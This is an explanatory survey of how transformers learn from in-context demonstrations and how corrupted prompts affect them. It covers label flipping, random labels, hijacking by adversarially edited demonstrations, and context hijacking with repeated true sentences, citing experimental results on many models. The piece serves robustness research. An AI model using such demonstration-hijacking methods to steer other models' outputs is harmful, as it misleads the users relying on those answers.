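# Transformer architecture and the adversarial robustness of in-context learning

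## In-context learning, attention and the ways a prompt can be corrupted

A transformer is a neural network that uses an operation called attention to relate the parts of a sequence, such as a text, to one another. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and most large language models use a version of it. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by training it to predict the next piece of text over a very large collection. After pretraining, the model can still learn a new task from examples in its input, called the prompt. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues define this ability, in-context learning, as producing the right output for a new input after a series of input-output pairs, with no update to the weights.

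Wrong or manipulated examples in the prompt can mislead a model that learns in context. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the model's answers stay correct when someone alters the input to make them wrong.

A prompt for judging film reviews might look like this:

```
Two hours I will never get back.   ->  negative
The cast is superb.                ->  positive
Dull from start to finish.         ->  negative
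I laughed all the way through.     ->  positive
A warm and clever film.            ->
```

Each of the first four lines is a demonstration, which pairs an input (the review) with its label (the word after the arrow). The last line is the query, the input whose label the model must predict. Even without demonstrations, a pretrained model would probably answer "positive" from its prior knowledge, because its training text contains a lot of praise and complaint. If someone swapped all four labels, the demonstrations would favor "negative", and the output would depend on whether they or the prior knowledge had more influence.

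### From tokens to an answer

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector. Each layer uses the residual stream to compute an update, then adds that update to the stream. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The number of layers is the model's depth; GPT-3 has 96. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

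The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights. The heads work in parallel and the layer adds their outputs together, so a head that carries a wrong label to the final position contributes to the same sum as one that carries a correct label. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it.

Language models of this type also have a causal mask, which lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. In the film prompt, the model processes the first review without information from the later ones, while the final position can use all four demonstrations. A wrong label can change the answer only if some head moves its influence to that final position, either directly or through positions in between.

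### Softmax attention and linear attention

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. (The query vector exists at every position; "query" alone means the last input of the prompt.) The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ scores how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$. Standard attention, or softmax attention, turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted sum of the value vectors:

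$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and the condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. Linear attention leaves both out. In the words of *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023), it "simply replaces softmax with mean":

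$$o_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j$$

Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and −1 (after any scaling). Softmax attention gives them weights of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and linear attention gives 0.67, 0.33 and −0.33. If the first score rises to 20, its softmax weight rises to almost 1, the maximum, while its linear weight rises to 6.67 and keeps growing with the score. The output of softmax attention is always a weighted average of the value vectors, which limits how much one position's score can change it. A position with an enormous value vector can still shift the average a lot.

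Theorists drop the softmax to make the mathematics tractable. *Context Collapse* (2026) explains that linear attention lets one write out the model's loss on in-context regression explicitly. *Linear Attention Is (Maybe) All You Need (to Understand Transformer Optimization)* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2023) gives two further reasons. Earlier work had shown that softmax attention needs two heads to match one linear head on linear regression, and the paper's own three-layer linear transformers reproduced several peculiarities of training full transformers, such as the large advantage of the Adam optimiser over plain stochastic gradient descent. This similarity in training does not establish that the two kinds of attention fail in the same way under attack.

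Linear and softmax attention may learn differently from the demonstrations in a prompt. According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a linear attention layer can carry out one step of ordinary gradient descent, a small correction in the direction that reduces the error on the demonstrations. A softmax layer carries out a different step, which gives more weight to demonstrations whose inputs are closer to the query and adapts its size to the context. Softmax attention did better on the study's synthetic classification task.

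Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove that the output of a softmax attention layer approaches that of a linear one as the prompt grows longer, if the tokens are drawn independently from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. For long prompts, this lets theorists transfer results about training from linear to softmax attention. But the proof requires every token to come from the same distribution, and a prompt that an attacker has partly written does not meet that condition.

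### Regression with a hidden rule

Film reviews are poor material for proofs, since nobody can write down their distribution. Garg and colleagues used a problem in which everything is explicit, and much of the later theory has adopted it. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. For each prompt the experimenter draws a hidden weight vector $w$ in the same way (it has nothing to do with the network's own weights) and labels every input with

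$$y = w\cdot x = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d .$$

The model receives the pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$ and a query $x_{\text{query}}$, and must output $w \cdot x_{\text{query}}$. Each prompt has a new $w$, so the network cannot store the rule in its weights during training. It can instead store a procedure for inferring $w$, or something equivalent, from the demonstrations.

Take $d=2$. The demonstrations $x_1=(1,0)$ with $y_1=3$ and $x_2=(0,1)$ with $y_2=-1$ imply $w=(3,-1)$, so the query $(2,1)$ has the label 5.

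Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type from scratch on such prompts, with $d=20$. Its squared error, divided by $d$, was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear rule, reaches zero error after 20. Memorisation cannot explain the transformer's results, because training used 32 million hidden vectors and the best of them would still have left an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), observe that least squares is also an in-context learner in the formal sense, because it maps a prompt to a prediction. Transformers are unusual because they acquire the procedure through training.

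Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, brought attacks into this setting, with $d=20$ and $N=40$. For the linear transformer they put each demonstration in one column of a matrix and write a zero where the missing label belongs:

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&\cdots&x_N&x_{\text{query}}\\ y_1&\cdots&y_N&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad f(E)=E+W^{PV}E\cdot\frac{E^{\top}W^{KQ}E}{N}$$

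This is linear attention in matrix form. $W^{KQ}$ merges the key and query matrices, $W^{PV}$ merges the value matrix with the output projection, and the added $E$ is the residual stream. The prediction appears in the bottom right corner of $f(E)$, where $E$ has a zero. The model does not encode position, so the order of the demonstrations does not affect the prediction.

In this test bed, a method can resist corruption only if the prompt contains more demonstrations than unknowns. If an attacker changes $y_1$ from 3 to 10 in the two-dimensional example, the demonstrations fit $w=(10,-1)$ perfectly and the answer becomes 19. No method could detect the change, because two demonstrations are just enough to determine two unknowns. A third would reveal a conflict, and a fourth would generally identify the corrupted label. With 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, and at most ten of them corrupted,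 any vector that fits 30 of the 40 also fits at least 20 clean ones, and so must be the true $w$. The prompt therefore contains enough information to recover the right answer. Finding that vector efficiently is harder. Anwar and colleagues note that efficient robust methods even for linear regression have made significant progress only in the last decade.

### Five kinds of corruption

Researchers have corrupted prompts in ways that differ in what they change and in whether the result is still true.

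| Corruption | What changes | In the film-review prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Labels, with no consistent direction | A careless annotator gets a few labels wrong |
| Label flipping | A set share of the labels, each to its opposite | Two of the four demonstrations have the wrong label |
| Free edit | One label or one input, or several, to whatever the attacker likes | A string of words found by computer search replaces one review |
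| Context hijacking | Only the choice of context; all of it is true | "Less warm and less clever than the first film", correctly marked negative, appears ten times |
| Perturbed query | The query; the demonstrations stay clean | Small spelling changes in the last review |

Random noise is the mildest of these corruptions because errors with no consistent direction tend to cancel out. Garg and colleagues added noise of variance 1 to labels with a variance of 20. Their model, trained without noise, performed about as well as least squares, except when the number of demonstrations was close to 20.

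Label flipping always changes a label from the right answer to the wrong one. Flipping half the labels in a prompt leaves no usable rule, but flipping all of them leaves a consistent one, the reverse of the usual task. A model that then answers "negative" to a positive review has learned from its demonstrations, and whether that counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted.

With free edits, the attacker chooses the replacement for its effect on the model's output. In 2023, *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* described robustness to altered demonstrations as unexplored. Anwar and colleagues distinguish label attacks, feature attacks (which change the input $x$) and joint attacks (which change both the input and the label), and specify how many demonstrations the attacker may change.

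In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish context hijacking from such edits because everything in the context is factually correct. In their example, GPT-2 models complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "basketball" if the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" is repeated often enough beforehand. Filtering out false statements would not help against this. In their mathematical version, the misleading demonstrations closely resemble the query but lie just across the boundary between the two classes, so their true label is the opposite of the query's.

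Results for one kind of corruption do not carry over to another, so a claim that in-context learning is robust or fragile should specify the corruption. The regression transformer is the clearest example. Garg and colleagues found it robust to random noise in all the labels. Anwar and colleagues trained an 8-layer model on the same task with the same set-up, and could bring its output very close to a value of their choosing by altering the input of a single demonstration. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, report the same contrast across the wider literature, where in-context learning is robust to noisy labels but extremely fragile under attack.

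### Targets and measures

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular output the attacker chose, and it is called a hijacking attack when it works by changing demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues compare hijacking with jailbreaking, where any unsafe response counts as a success.

Researchers usually measure the effect of label flipping by plotting accuracy against the share of labels flipped. If a model ignores the demonstrations, the line stays flat at the accuracy the model gets from prior knowledge alone. If it follows them completely, its accuracy on a two-label task falls to about 50% when half the labels are wrong, and towards zero when all of them are. The slope shows how much the model relies on the labels in the prompt.

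In regression, Anwar and colleagues average two squared errors over many prompts, where $\hat y$ is the model's prediction and $y_{\text{bad}}$ the attacker's target:

$$\text{ground-truth error}=(\hat y-w\cdot x_{\text{query}})^2,\qquad \text{targeted attack error}=(\hat y-y_{\text{bad}})^2$$

An untargeted attacker tries to increase the ground-truth error, while a hijacker tries to reduce the error relative to a chosen target. Suppose the true answer is 5, the target is 19 and the model outputs 12. Both squared errors are 49, so the attack has made the answer wrong without producing the target. In practice, attacks that Anwar and colleagues derived for linear transformers caused large ground-truth errors in GPT-2-style models but did not bring the output to the target.

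Li and colleagues measure context hijacking by counting how many repetitions of the misleading sentence it takes to change the answer. For a perturbed query, the natural measure is the error rate under the worst perturbation up to a fixed size.

### Architectural and learned weakness

Mondal and Jagtap call for analyses that separate weaknesses in what transformers have learned from structural limits of attention. The distinction can be made exact, because an architecture fixes the form of a computation, including the type of attention, the number of heads and the depth, while training chooses the weights. A weakness is architectural if every choice of weights that solves the task on clean prompts has it, and learned if other weights in the same architecture would solve the task on clean prompts without it. The definitions require success on clean prompts because a model that ignores its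 demonstrations resists every corruption of them but is useless for in-context learning.

A single set of robust weights is enough to show that a weakness is learned rather than architectural. Showing that it is architectural requires a proof that covers all possible weights. A failed attempt to train a robust model is not enough, because the training may have missed a solution that exists. Even a theorem may cover only the weights that one training procedure reaches. For example, Anwar and colleagues prove that altering one demonstration can set the output of a single-layer linear transformer to any number, but they state the result for a model trained by gradient descent from a particular starting point.

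Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail, is the most direct way to look for better weights. Anwar and colleagues found that it made the same 8-layer architecture considerably harder to hijack, so at least part of that weakness was learned. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a stronger result for perturbed queries when the inputs come from overlapping Gaussian clusters. A sufficiently deep linear transformer with adversarial pretraining approaches the best robustness any method could achieve, while one with standard pretraining cannot reach it even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. The proof assumes clean demonstrations, so it does not show how robust the same architecture could be when the demonstrations are corrupted.

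## Wrong labels in the prompt: learning from them or ignoring them

A model that learns from its demonstrations has to change its answers once enough labels change, because in a prompt without instructions only the labels show which rule the user wants. If flipping labels doesn't change a model's accuracy, the model may be good at discounting errors, or it may never have used the labels. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how much the labels matter, partly because the usual tests don't distinguish these two cases.

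### Three idealised learners

Suppose a model answers 90% of queries correctly on a task with two equally common labels, such as judging film reviews, when every demonstration is labelled correctly. If someone then flips a share $f$ of the demonstration labels, the effect on accuracy depends on how the model uses the demonstrations.

A prior-only learner takes at most the format from the demonstrations and answers from prior knowledge, so it stays at 90%.

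A majority learner checks whether most demonstrations fit the usual meaning of the labels or the reverse, and applies that rule to the query. Its accuracy remains 90% as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. When more than half are wrong, it always gives the opposite of its usual answer, so its accuracy falls to 10%. When exactly half are wrong, there is no majority and it can only guess.

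A proportional learner matches its answers to the mix of labels. It applies the usual rule with probability $1-f$ and the reversed rule with probability $f$:

$$\text{accuracy}=0.9(1-f)+0.1f=0.9-0.8f.$$

| Labels flipped | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-only learner | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Majority learner | 90 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Proportional learner | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

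A majority learner suits prompts where a few careless label errors are expected, because it uses the demonstrations but tolerates a minority of mistakes. With 25% of the labels flipped, it scores the same as a prior-only learner, which learns nothing from the demonstrations. With 50% or 100% flipped, it scores the same as a proportional learner, whose accuracy falls with every wrong label.

Robustness to wrong labels can therefore only show up when fewer than 50% of the labels are wrong, where the correct rule still has more support than its reverse. A high score there counts as robustness only if the same model's accuracy collapses above 50%, which proves that it was using the labels. A test with 75% wrong labels is not enough on its own, even though the three scores differ, because real models may mix strategies. A model that answered a quarter of the queries from prior knowledge and the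 rest by majority would also score 30% on that test, although it would lose no accuracy with 25% wrong labels.

Another solution is to remove the prior knowledge by replacing the labels "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar". Prior knowledge then can't indicate which label goes with praise, so a prior-only learner scores 50%. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the three learners would score 50%, 90% and 70%, provided the other two can learn the new labels equally well.

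The number of demonstrations matters too. Suppose a model starts with odds of $O$ to 1 that the labels have their usual meaning, and assumes that each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being a mistake. After $c$ demonstrations that fit the usual meaning and $w$ that fit the reverse, Bayes' rule gives the odds

$$O\times\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{c-w}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, each surplus reversed label divides the odds in favour of the usual meaning by nine. A model that starts at 100 to 1 switches to the reversed meaning after a surplus of three, and one that starts at a million to one switches after seven. The majority learner starts at even odds, and the prior-only learner starts at infinite odds. Four reversed demonstrations would leave the million-to-one model at about 150 to 1 in favour of the usual meaning, so an experiment with short prompts can make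 a model look incapable of following reversed labels when it only needs more of them.

### Random labels and the first measurements

Before 2022, most researchers assumed that demonstrations worked as training examples do, by showing which label goes with which input. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They ran each model with a direct method, which picks the most probable label given the input, and a channel method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations from one of 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. In the main comparison, they replaced every label with one drawn at random from the task's own labels, which flips about half of them in a two-label task.

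Nearly all the models lost between 0 and 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even demonstrations with only wrong labels gave better results than no demonstrations. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost the most in that test, dropping nearly 10 points in classification.

Staying accurate despite random labels is characteristic of a prior-only learner, and Min and colleagues concluded that a model may ignore the task its demonstrations define and rely instead on what it learned in pretraining. The demonstrations still helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer. For instance, when the researchers replaced the labels with random English words, models using the direct method did 5 to 16 points worse than with random labels from the right set.

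One of the six models, MetaICL, is GPT-2 Large with further training on many tasks presented as demonstrations. Random labels lower its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, the smallest drop among the six. Min and colleagues suspect that this training encourages a model to rely on the easiest cues, such as format. MetaICL has the same architecture as GPT-2 Large, so its lower sensitivity to labels must come from the further training.

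The result has two weaknesses. Several models using the direct method did little better than random guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could barely lower their accuracy. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For example, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points from random labels on a set of financial news sentences.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, pursued these exceptions. On a hate-speech dataset, they found that GPT-J's accuracy differed by about 80 points between all-correct and all-wrong labels. To compare tasks, they defined sensitivity as the slope $\beta_1$ of a straight line fitted to accuracy $y$ against the percentage $s$ of correct labels:

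$$y=\beta_0+\beta_1 s.$$

Across 17 classification datasets, the average slope was about 0.31, meaning that each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. Slopes for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. Sensitivity was usually below 0.1 on tasks the models could barely do, which supports the suspicion that some of the apparent robustness in the earlier study was a failure to learn the task. Yoo and colleagues therefore warn against relying on sensitivity alone.

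Part of the sensitivity came from changes in label frequency rather than from learning a rule. In a dataset where most examples carry one label, flipping labels also changes which label is most common in the prompt. When the researchers balanced the two labels in the prompts of such datasets, sensitivity fell, though it still averaged 0.189 for the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J.

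A straight line also gives a misleading picture of the majority learner. A line fitted to the five columns of the table above has a slope of 0.8 for the proportional learner and 0.96 for the majority learner. By this measure, the majority learner is more sensitive, even though it tolerates a minority of wrong labels perfectly. High sensitivity is good evidence that a model uses the labels, but it does not show how well the model performs when a few of them are wrong.

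Yoo and colleagues also compared five models ranging from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion). Sensitivity generally rose with size up to about 6 billion parameters and then levelled off, while accuracy with correct labels kept rising. They had considered that larger models might instead depend less on the labels because they have more prior knowledge.

### Flipped and unrelated labels in larger models

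The best-known evidence on model size comes from Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They tested five families of models, OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Their prompts were longer than those of the earlier studies, with 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 in total for a two-label task. Each text followed the word "Input" and each label followed "Output", with no description of the task. The researchers flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels but scored answers against the correct labels, using 100 test queries per dataset.

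With correct labels, text-davinci-002, the strongest InstructGPT model, averaged 90.3% accuracy. With every label flipped, it averaged 22.5%. Following the flipped labels completely would have lowered its accuracy to 9.7%, so it showed about 84% of the full drop. PaLM fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy mostly stayed flat, and often did not drop below guessing even when every label was wrong. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale.

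They then consistently replaced each original label with one unrelated to the task, "foo" or "bar". Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, which again suggests that the small models had been relying on the meaning of the labels. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM's accuracy was close to chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and well above it at 540 billion. Other arbitrary labels, such as numbers, letters and names of fruit, worked about as well as "foo" and "bar" for a large Codex model.

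A model that does not follow flipped labels may be unable to learn any new rule from a prompt, or it may be able to learn one but give more weight to what it already knows. Comparing the two experiments distinguishes these cases. The mid-sized InstructGPT model text-curie-001 could learn a new rule but gave more weight to its prior knowledge. On film reviews, it followed the demonstrations up to 74 points more often when they used unrelated labels than when they used reversed ones. Wei and colleagues did not try flipping a minority of the "foo" and "bar" labels, a change that would have tested robustness without interference from prior knowledge.

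Wei and colleagues' claim about scale has exceptions in both directions. The accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) fell to chance but not below it when every label was flipped. Because of this, they count every GPT-3 model as "small", which makes the claim partly circular. The largest one was also at chance on two of the tasks with correct labels. When the task was to tell subjective from objective sentences, even small models followed the flipped labels. Wei and colleagues could not explain why, but weaker prior associations with those two labels would produce such a result.

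The comparison across PaLM models is the cleanest, because they share their training data and procedure, while the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models were not public. The trend was weaker in PaLM than in InstructGPT. Among 2022 models, larger ones clearly tended to follow flipped labels more, but the experiments do not show that size was the cause, and theorists disagree about why it should matter.

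### Smaller models that partly follow flipped labels

Results from more recent small models complicate the claim further. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight demonstrations. Kumar concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels at all. In his view, pretraining fixes the meaning of a word like "positive" so firmly that demonstrations can only refine how the model applies it.

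The main evidence for this is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The rate counts only answers that equal both the true label and the flipped label. Those two labels always differ, so no answer can qualify, and the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly. Krishna Kumar also describes the outputs as incoherent answers that match neither the demonstrations nor the truth, but with only two labels, every valid answer matches one or the other.

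His accuracy figures are more informative. These are the results for sentiment in short film reviews:

| Model | No demonstrations | 8 correct | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 90.5 | 91.9 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 92.5 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 63.8 | 90.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 91.8 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
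| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 48.9 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 94.1 | 90.7 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 89.6 | 93.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

The base (pretrained-only) version of Llama 3.1 8B dropped to 37.4% accuracy after eight flipped demonstrations, about two-thirds of the way to a full reversal. This model has 8 billion parameters and saw a quarter as many demonstrations as Wei and colleagues used. Every model in the table lost accuracy between four and eight flipped demonstrations, and most lost a lot, so longer prompts would probably have lowered their scores further.

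*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) supports this reading. In its test on financial news with three sentiment labels, a language model eventually followed flipped labels, but only after far more demonstrations than it needed to adopt a persona. The Bayesian calculation above predicts this delay when the starting belief is strong.

Krishna Kumar's prompts also began with an instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of the review as POS or NEG, which the flipped demonstrations contradicted. The prompts used by Wei and colleagues had no such instruction, which may have made it easier for large models to follow the flipped labels.

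His results agree with those of Wei and colleagues in that none of the eight models reversed its answers as thoroughly as text-davinci-002. But they conflict with the idea that small models do not respond to flipped labels. The effect also showed no steady trend with size within the Gemma family, where the 4-billion-parameter model was the least affected and the 12-billion one the most. All three Gemma models had instruction tuning, which can hide an effect of size.

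Base models from a single family provide clearer evidence. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured how strongly Qwen3 base models prefer the label that flipped demonstrations call for. The preference grew gradually with model size, from none at 0.6 billion parameters to odds of almost three to one at 8 billion. The relation Wei and colleagues reported therefore holds in this family too, but at much smaller sizes and without a sudden jump.

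### When every demonstration has the same label

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows that labels can have a large effect on small models. Liu gave six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all carried the same label. In the main task, the label "dog" or "cat" follows a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks". When all eight labels were "cat", the models labelled at most 12% of the dogs correctly, and four of the six scored 0%, rounded to the nearest percent or finer. The models for which Liu gives a baseline without demonstrations answered 90 to 100% of the queries correctly in that setting, so the labels overrode knowledge that the models had.

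 In a version with four animals, accuracy fell from between 78 and 92% to zero.

In Liu's prompts, a model can produce this failure by repeating the label it has seen, whatever the query. Learning a reversed rule is different, because both labels appear in the flipping experiments and a model has to connect them with inputs to reverse its answers. None of the three idealised learners simply repeats a label, and a balanced flipping test would miss a model that did, because it would score 50% at every flip rate. Such repetition may also explain the high sensitivity Yoo and colleagues found on datasets with one dominant label.

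Nonsense labels had a similar effect. When the labels in the eight demonstrations were a mix of five meaningless tokens, such as "foo" and "vex", the four models in this test gave those tokens 42 to 67% of the total probability and the correct answer, "dog", less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in a prompt as the only permitted answers. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the set of labels matters even when their pairing with the inputs does not.

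Liu reports the largest effect in the largest model, Qwen3 8B, which fell from 86% with balanced labels to zero. The 1-billion-parameter models also fell to zero, so small models can be highly responsive to which labels appear in a prompt, even if they respond weakly to a reversed pairing. Qwen3 8B fell further because it did better on the balanced prompts, so its larger drop is not evidence that size makes models more vulnerable.

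### The effect of instruction tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, which is called instruction tuning. Wei and colleagues compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. Flan-PaLM was better at learning unrelated labels, by 9.6 points at the smallest size, but its accuracy never fell below chance when every label was flipped. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthened both the ability to learn from demonstrations and the reliance on the usual meaning of words, but strengthened the reliance on usual meaning more.

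In Wei and colleagues' data, text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned InstructGPT model, followed flipped labels more closely than any PaLM model, so instruction-tuned models do not always ignore flipped labels. They did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not establish that the two families differed only in tuning. Their comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM therefore shows only the effect of one tuning recipe on one model family.

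Later comparisons point to a smaller effect. In Krishna Kumar's tests, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B followed eight flipped demonstrations less often than the base version did on four of the five two-label tasks. On hate speech, it scored 53.7%, compared with 34.6% for the base version. Gao and Gao found that instruction tuning made the influence of both the demonstrations and word meaning about 2.5 times as strong in Qwen3 4B, so the balance between them stayed almost unchanged.

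The format of the prompt can matter as much as the tuning. Liu found that two instruction-tuned models were still highly vulnerable to one-sided labels in plain-text prompts, with accuracy gaps of 52 to 87 points. Putting the prompt into the models' chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B and reversed the effect for Qwen 2.5 7B. Two models are too few for a general conclusion, but results from plain-text prompts may not hold in a chat product.

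### Current models

No published flipped-label test seems to cover the frontier or reasoning models of 2026. (A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.) The large models that Wei and colleagues tested date from 2022 or earlier. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) ran a flipped-label sentiment test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large model from that year. The more recent tests by Krishna Kumar and by Gao and Gao cover only open models of up to 12 billion parameters. The 22.5% for text-davinci-002 therefore does not show how a current frontier model would behave.

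The closest recent experiment uses the task from the previous section, regression with a hidden rule. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) gave language models demonstrations and a description that pointed to a likely value of the hidden weight vector. The prompt also stated how precise the description was and how likely it was to be relevant. Without reasoning, every model used a very precise description far less than an ideal Bayesian predictor would. With reasoning, most came close to that predictor's accuracy. When one description in ten was in fact irrelevant, the three models tested with reasoning relied less on a description that the demonstrations contradicted.

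These models could therefore discount an unreliable part of the prompt. But the demonstrations in this experiment were accurate apart from random noise, and the prompt included a warning about the description. The experiment doesn't show whether a reasoning model would notice, without a warning, that a quarter of its demonstrations had the wrong labels.

### A defect or obedience to the prompt

Wei and colleagues treat following flipped labels as an ability, and describe learning arbitrary labels as a form of symbolic reasoning. Yoo and colleagues call insensitivity to wrong labels useful, for instance when a developer supplements a small set of demonstrations with synthetic ones that contain mistakes. Following wrong labels would therefore count as a success in the first study and a weakness in the second.

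When every label in a prompt is reversed, the model's answers cannot settle whether it should follow the labels or ignore them. Suppose a complaints department searches for angry reviews and labels them "positive" because they match the search. The department wants the model to follow these reversed labels. But an attacker who flips every label in an ordinary prompt can produce exactly the same text. A model has no basis for treating identical prompts differently, so any fixed answer will be wrong in one of the two cases. Better weights or a different architecture would not help, because the prompt lacks information about the user's intention.

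When only a minority of the labels are wrong, the two views agree on what the model should do. Most demonstrations still support the correct rule, so a model that follows the prompt as a whole should give the right answer. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 70% when a quarter of the labels are flipped is a defect on either view. The studies' main results come from random labels and full flipping, so they provide little evidence about this case.

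Obedience also fails to explain some model behavior. If a model were following the rule that the user's demonstrations seemed to call for, moving one of them should make little difference. Liu found that a single correct demonstration just before the query raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, although the other seven had the opposing label. The same demonstration had no effect at the start of the prompt.

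The demonstrations in a prompt can also conflict with its instruction. In Krishna Kumar's experiment, a model that gave the flipped label followed the demonstrations rather than the instruction above them. Yoo and colleagues found that more detailed task descriptions made accuracy less sensitive to wrong labels, as one would expect if the output depends on the relative influence of the two. A developer who knows what the labels should mean can therefore use a clear description to make the model less likely to follow demonstrations that contradict it.

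Training models to ignore demonstrations that conflict with prior knowledge would have a drawback, because the prior knowledge is sometimes wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports results on counting tasks with images that contradicted ordinary world knowledge. Without demonstrations, the models, which interpret images as well as text, often gave the correct answer almost no probability. With 16 correct demonstrations, that probability rose sharply, while the results on ordinary images hardly changed. A model trained to ignore those demonstrations would have kept making the original mistakes.

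## Attacks on the examples given to pretrained language models

The researchers who flipped labels did not look for the most harmful errors, but an attacker can, often with a program that searches for them. The attacks described here change the demonstrations but not the user's query.

### One wrong example among eight

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) seriously harmed model performance without searching for an effective attack. They used two tasks on which models can only guess when given no demonstrations. In one, the model must infer which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stands for from examples such as "4 ? 2 = 6". In the other, invented words stand for real ones. They changed the answer in a single demonstration so that it fitted a different rule, such as multiplication instead of addition.

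One wrong demonstration lowered the accuracy of four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58 points in the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also contained seven correct demonstrations. Most of the new errors followed the wrong demonstration. When Qwen3 4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one in the arithmetic task, it used that demonstration's rule 81% of the time, compared with 71% for Llama 3.2 3B. The size of the drop also depended on the wrong demonstration's position in the prompt.

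The flipping studies provided little evidence about such a small minority of wrong labels. A learner that followed the majority of demonstrations would have been unaffected. With even starting odds and the 10% error rate used earlier, Bayes' rule favours the correct rule by more than 500,000 to one when seven demonstrations support it and one contradicts it. The models clearly used their demonstrations, but they gave the one wrong demonstration far too much influence.

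### Correct examples that lower accuracy

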